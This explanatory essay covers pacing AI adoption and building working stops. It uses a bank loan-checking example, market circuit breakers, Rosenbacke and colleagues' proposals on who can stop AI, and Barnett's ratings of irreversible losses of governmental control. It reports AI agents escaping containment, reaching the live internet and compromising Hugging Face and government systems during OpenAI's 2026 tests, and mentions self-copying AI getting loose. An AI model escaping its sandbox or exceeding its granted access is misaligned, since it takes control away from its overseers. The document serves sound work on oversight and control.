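The best speed of adoption is slower than firms would choose, because no firm counts the longer retraining queue it creates for other firms' former employees. That speed rises with retraining capacity, so Levy Yeyati recommends investing in retraining and letting adoption speed up as capacity grows. His conclusion depends on the eventual amount of automation being fixed and on discouraged workers never returning to the workforce. It also assumes there are jobs to retrain for, which may not hold if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do.

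### What slowing costs

A delay is worth its cost if it prevents enough expected harm. Suppose a one-year delay to some use of AI costs $50 billion in lost benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $5 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Few uses of AI could cause a loss that large, so by this test, it is better to delay a few dangerous uses than to slow all of them. Delay can also be self-defeating where later users would have learned from early ones how to use a technology well. Lehr and Restrepo leave this benefit of early use out of their model.

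An AI company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its rivals. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for six, a rival will build the world's most advanced AI only three months later than the leader would have.

Governments face the same problem. In September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was "leading China by a lot". Fear of rivals is a much weaker objection to pacing the use of AI in a hospital or a bank, where a slower start loses some business but gives no one a strategic advantage.

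### Replacing a check before it disappears

Many of these decisions will fall to organisations that are about to automate a step in which people catch mistakes. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Find the function that is about to disappear. People often do more than their official task, such as noticing odd cases, refusing bad ones and knowing how to do the work by hand.
2. Install the replacement while the people are still there, and run both for long enough to compare what they catch.
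3. Let volume grow only as fast as measured checking capacity, which is the number of items reviewers can handle while still finding planted errors.
4. Write the stopping rule before expanding. It needs a number that triggers the stop and a person who carries it out.
5. Test the stop on an ordinary working day, and time it.

The order matters because an organisation that lets its staff go first can no longer compare the replacement with them.

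Suppose a bank has 50 clerks who each decide 20 small-business loan applications a day, or 1,000 in all. It wants AI agents to make the decisions and plans to keep ten clerks to check them. A proper check takes a clerk as long as making the decision, so the ten can check 200 a day. If they tried to check all 1,000, they would either fall behind by 800 a day or, like the overloaded code reviewers, start approving decisions without reading them.

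The bank can instead divide the work by risk. Perhaps 100 of each day's decisions are high-stakes, such as a refusal that would force a business to close, and the checkers examine all of those. They spend the rest of their time on a random sample of 100 from the other 900.

The clerks would also have noticed odd patterns, such as florists being refused again and again, which ten checkers are more likely to miss. The bank could look for these patterns with a weekly count of refusals by trade and district. Running the count for a few months before any clerks leave would show whether it catches the patterns they notice.

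To set the stopping rule, suppose that 1% of the low-stakes decisions are normally wrong, that a faulty software update would raise that to 5%, and that the checkers recognise every error in the decisions they examine.

| Errors in the daily sample that trigger a stop | Chance of a false alarm on a normal day | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 88% |
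| 4 or more | 1.8% | 74% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 38% |

With a trigger of four, the bank would stop needlessly about once every 54 working days and would have a 93% chance of catching the fault within two days. But on each bad day the agents would make about 45 wrong low-stakes decisions, and the checkers would see only five of them. The bank should therefore hold low-stakes decisions for two days before telling the applicants, so that it can still correct most of the wrong ones.

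To double its volume to 2,000 decisions a day, the bank would have to make 300 checks a day, 200 of high-stakes decisions and 100 of the sample, so it must first train five more checkers. The sample can stay the same size, as in code review, but a fault would do twice as much damage before anyone stopped it. That is a reason to test each update on a small share of applications first.

A test of the stop would probably also show that the staff can't keep up without the agents. Ten people can decide only 200 applications a day, so a five-day stop would leave 4,000 waiting. Managers who know this will hesitate to stop the agents. The bank could keep the previous version of the agents ready to take over low-stakes decisions, so that stopping the new version would leave a smaller backlog.

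### Choosing an instrument

The bank's rule combines a limit on volume with an automatic stop. Other situations call for different instruments.

| Instrument | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release to a growing number of users | Faults that appear quickly in use | Rare faults may not appear among a few users |
| Cap on volume | Work where people can measure checking capacity | Holds back harmless and harmful uses alike |
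| Automatic halt | Systems with one trusted measure and one place to stop them | People may rush to act before the halt |
| Compulsory insurance | Risks that insurers can estimate | Raises the cost of risk but cannot stop a system that day |
| Named person with authority to stop | Dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules | The person may be afraid to act, or a superior may overrule her |

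Each stage of a staged release needs enough use to reveal faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 uses. A stage should therefore end after a set number of uses rather than weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. These partners are probably more careful than the public, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the public won't deliberately misuse the model.

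American stock exchanges introduced automatic market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The exchanges set these levels in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic whether to stop trading. On four days in March 2020, trading stopped at 7% and restarted 15 minutes later.

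A badly placed trigger can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices had fallen 5%, investors had reason to sell before the market closed, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. An AI rule could backfire in the same way if companies rushed to launch products as a known limit approached.

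Exchanges also have advantages that AI regulators lack. Everyone can see the price, trades go through a small number of exchanges, and a 15-minute pause does little harm. AI adoption as a whole has no agreed measure of danger and no central point where it can be paused. This kind of pause is therefore easier to copy inside one bank or one cloud computing service than across an economy.

### Naming who can stop, and timing the checks

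An automatic rule covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of, so somebody must also have the authority to stop for other reasons. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time until nobody can refuse. It calls for AI companies, and the firms that use AI, to state publicly who can stop a system, which outsider checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer must contain a person's name, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. If nobody has tested the stop, the company should admit it.

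Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have companies record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. Reviewers would later judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out well. Judging people by outcomes teaches them to protect themselves, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. To measure control, they prefer counting the decisions that changed after an objection to counting stops, because frequent stops could come from a vigilant supervisor or from careless work earlier on.

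AI agents also need an owner because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs and everyone has forgotten its purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless somebody renews it.

For AI developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two durations for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time to check is how long an independent team takes to complete a review that it defined beforehand. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and a single team needs six months to review each one. The team finishes reviewing the first model six months after that model is ready, the second eight months after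 it is ready, and the third ten months after. By the end of the third review, the company has finished two newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that carry over "review debt".

Neither number measures safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. A company could also start the building clock late or define the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the company to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. They also want an independent supervisor to eventually keep the clocks.

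Their evidence for these proposals is thin. They list fifty older arrangements, from the football referee to the two keys for launching a nuclear missile, but describe these as illustrations, not proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. Publication has the advantage that one company can start next week without slowing down or revealing how its models work, but because it doesn't require a company to slow down, publication alone would not stop anything.

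### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Its task was to search a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped that training run and later paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until 1 October.

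According to Condon, OpenAI decided on the wider pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that other agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. By then, about five days had passed since the escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, which is a good reason to test shutdown mechanisms before they are needed.

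In November, OpenAI described a better brake in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Outsiders could verify a limit stated in seconds, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would want them to watch a test.

Those 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. Earlier in 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests broke out of their restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A faster switch would have saved almost none of the roughly two months it took to recognise the problem.

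OpenAI also chose the conditions for restarting. Condon quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the judgement to the company. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it rewrote its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Pausing was better than carrying on, but rules written during a pause are open to pressure from everyone who wants the pause to end.

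A stop inside one company has no effect on its competitors. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses 20% more computing power, and that days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that runs such monitoring can do only about 83% as much other work as one that does not.

An internal stop also cannot recall a model that somebody has already copied, or protect the public from managers who decide not to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and compatible international approaches.

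### What governments could lose for good

Governments can require every company to stop only if they can find the computers involved and tell what those computers are doing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Countries would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and inspect one another. He then rates how easily governments could reverse each of 15 developments that would undermine this plan.

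| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible (4) | People learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lose credibility |
| Difficult to reverse (6) | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new chip production spreads; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries or major powers go to war |
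| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Training methods become more efficient; a new approach needs far less computing power for training; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases such a model; AI that can survive and copy itself without human help gets loose |

The last group consists mostly of knowledge and software, which people can copy but cannot reliably take back. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other countries that no copy remained.

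Better training methods are just as hard to undo. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, getting the same result in two years would take about 11,000 chips at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end. Inspectors could find 11,000 chips in a large building but would struggle to find 28 in an office.

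Barnett advises acting early because nobody can see these thresholds in advance. Governments don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do once a company trains it. He recommends that they track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring devices, require companies to report their models' abilities and begin talks between the United States and China. These measures wouldn't stop AI development, and he argues that they would cost relatively little now. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a government that trusts liability or company reporting to control AI would need fewer of these measures. But the argument for starting early requires only that some of the losses be permanent and hard to foresee.

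A government could use the same powers to control its citizens or protect favoured companies. England's Licensing Act of 1662 largely confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, and let officials search for secret presses. This made it easier to suppress both dangerous books and honest criticism of the king. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, helped to enforce the system and profited from the lack of competition. A government that knew the location of every large group of AI chips, and could switch them off, would have similar power over newspapers, opposition parties and businesses that rely on AI. That power would be particularly dangerous in a state that no longer needed its people's labour.

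Barnett doesn't discuss this danger, but his test of reversibility applies to it too. A government can abolish a register of chip owners, but a tamper-resistant device that reports a chip's location lasts as long as the chip. Early action is therefore easiest to defend when it is narrow. Officials can count chips and measure the size of training runs without reading anyone's conversations. Legislators can also write a law that expires unless they renew it and that requires a court's approval for any shutdown longer than a few days. Such limits would reduce the risk of abuse, but a government that ignores its courts could also ignore these limits.

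### How replacements fail

A limit has little effect unless somebody enforces it. In the bank example, a manager might allow 1,300 decisions a day during a busy December and never go back to 1,000. The software should refuse the 1,001st decision of the day until a named person outside the lending department approves it and records why. Powers to intervene can also go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the regulator never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

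Triggers are often too late because people set them at the level of harm they want to avoid. If harm is doubling, the trigger has to allow for growth while the response is on its way:

trigger = greatest tolerable harm ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a regulator will tolerate 100 cases a month of some new fraud, cases double every four months, and shutting the service down takes eight months. The regulator should start the shutdown at 25 cases a month. If it waits for 100, there will be 400 a month by the time the service is shut down. This assumes the shutdown stops the fraud completely. A gradual brake must also act within the limit of about 1.44 doubling times.

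A company may also write the trigger so that it never applies. A promise to stop if a model causes "catastrophic harm" permits everything short of catastrophe. It is more useful to promise to stop if a model reaches the live internet from a closed test, because that trigger is much easier to meet.

Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect have reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and neither firm survived the scandal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a common fund instead, so that no company could punish a critical supervisor by withholding payment.

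An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for that idea. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe changing this system for a random group of factories. For these factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.
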